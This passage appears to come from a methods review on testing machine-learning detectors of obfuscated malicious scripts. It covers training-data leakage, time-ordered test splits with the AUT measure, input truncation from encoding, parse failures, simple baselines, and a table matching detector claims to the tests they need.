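It is harder to keep test files out of a language model's training data, because developers often don't disclose what that data contains. When Evertz and colleagues added 20% of the test data to the training data for models that detect security flaws, F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the malware in the JavaScript experiment came from a public collection on GitHub, so newer language models may already have trained on it. Scripts collected after a model's training ended provide a safer test.

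### Testing on later scripts

In use, a detector always meets scripts that appeared after its training. Random splits ignore this, and so does ordinary cross-validation, which usually puts at least one member of every malware family in the training data. Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- Harmless and malicious files in each test period must come from the same dates.
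- The share of malware in the test set must be close to its share in practice.

They applied these rules to 129,728 Android apps, about 10% of them malicious, by training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016. DREBIN's F1 fell from 0.91 in cross-validation to 0.58. Another detector, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. The obfuscation tools that attackers use also change over time, though these tests did not isolate the effect of obfuscation.

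If researchers break the second rule, a detector can learn to recognise a script's age. Erdemir and colleagues report that VirusTotal first detected their malicious samples no earlier than 2019 and last detected them in late 2024, but give no such dates for the harmless scripts. If the harmless scripts were mostly newer, SCORE could have learned features of recent code unrelated to malice.

The third rule prevents an unrealistic share of malware from inflating the results. The same MaMaDroid detector, trained on data with 90% malware, had an F1 of 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malicious but 0.30 when 10% were. F1 was higher in the first case because the test set had few harmless apps that the detector could mistake for malware.

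To summarise performance over *N* test periods, Pendlebury and colleagues use the area under time:

AUT = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)]/2, for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1

Here *f*(*k*) is a measure such as F1 in period *k*. If F1 is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months, the averages of adjacent months are 0.8 and 0.6, and AUT is their mean, 0.7. Researchers still need the monthly figures, because a detector that scores 0.7 every month has the same AUT but is not getting worse. To test the effect of obfuscation, they could calculate AUT separately for plain and obfuscated scripts.

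An extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that detectors may perform inconsistently over time even with regular retraining. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to stabilize, so very recent files in a time-ordered test of encoded malware may have wrong labels. Time-ordered tests also do not replace a test on unfamiliar families, because old families can remain active for years.

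### What reaches the detector

Obfuscation can affect results by changing how much of a script the detector receives. Evertz and colleagues found that in a third of the papers they reviewed, the models could not, or probably could not, take in all of the input. About 49% of the vulnerable functions they examined were longer than 512 tokens, and 29% were longer than 1,024. A model that loses the end of a function may never receive the flaw it is supposed to find.

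Encoding lengthens text, so an input limit cuts off more of it. SCORE's 512-byte limit keeps 85% of a plain string of 600 letters, but only 64% of it in Base64 and 32% in an encoded PowerShell command. In a matched-pair test, any resulting errors would count as an effect of encoding, although a higher limit might remove them. Reporting the share of each script that the detector received would help separate errors caused by truncation from those caused by the encoding itself. Reading order can also matter. SCORE missed 1.9% of malware with breadth-first order and 3.9% with depth-first order.

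Some scripts may not produce a usable syntax tree. Arp and colleagues warn that imprecise parsing can let malicious content go unnoticed. Suppose a parser fails on 100 of 1,000 malicious scripts, and the detector catches 880 of the other 900. Its true positive rate is 97.8% if researchers leave out the failures, but 88% if the system lets those scripts through. Flagging every script that fails to parse would catch the other 100 but could cause false alarms. Researchers therefore have to state what the system does with parse failures and count them among both malicious and benign scripts.

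Removing one kind of input shows which features a detector depends on. When Erdemir and colleagues trained MalConv2 on SCORE's nodes and bytes instead of bytes alone, its true positive rate rose by less than a percentage point, so the syntax tree added little to that network, at least on the whole test set. The missing test for SCORE itself would compare the full version with one without byte features on matched pairs. Arp and colleagues also recommend techniques that show which features influenced a verdict, like those that revealed DREBIN's reliance on play.google.com.

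### Comparison with simpler and decoding systems

A complex detector may do no better than a simple one. Arp and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier outperformed VulDeePecker, a neural network for finding security flaws, on the same data. Some buffer sizes seemed to occur only in flawed code or only in sound code, so a model could use them as shortcuts. A classifier like Lima's would be a useful baseline for tests of obfuscation. If it could separate malware from harmless scripts almost as well as a malware detector could, the test set would provide little evidence that either had learned to recognise malicious code.

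Arp and colleagues also recommend comparing learned systems with other methods of detection. Erdemir and colleagues did not compare SCORE with a system that they knew decoded scripts first. A fair comparison would test both systems on the same files at the same false positive rate, and would include decoding in the time per script. It would also keep the scripts that the decoding system failed to decode in that system's results. The results for those scripts would show where a detector that works without decoding is most useful.

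Matched pairs can measure the effect of a known encoding, but measuring how often that effect matters in practice requires a field test, like the one Montaruli and colleagues ran on PyPI.

The evidence that a detector needs depends on what its developers claim:

| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| "Resists Base64" | Working matched pairs in both classes, with only Base64 changed; separate results for encoded strings and whole scripts; both error rates at a fixed threshold, with counts and intervals |
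| "Resists unseen obfuscation" | The same tests with entire obfuscation tools left out of training, and results for each tool; malware families and later periods also left out |
| "Detects malice rather than obfuscation" | Separate error rates for obfuscated harmless scripts and plain malware, from sources that the detector cannot use as a shortcut |
| "Syntax trees provide the resistance" | The same detector trained with and without tree features, tested on the same matched pairs |
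| "Does not need decoding" | Comparison with a decode-first system on the same files, including errors, failed decoding and time |
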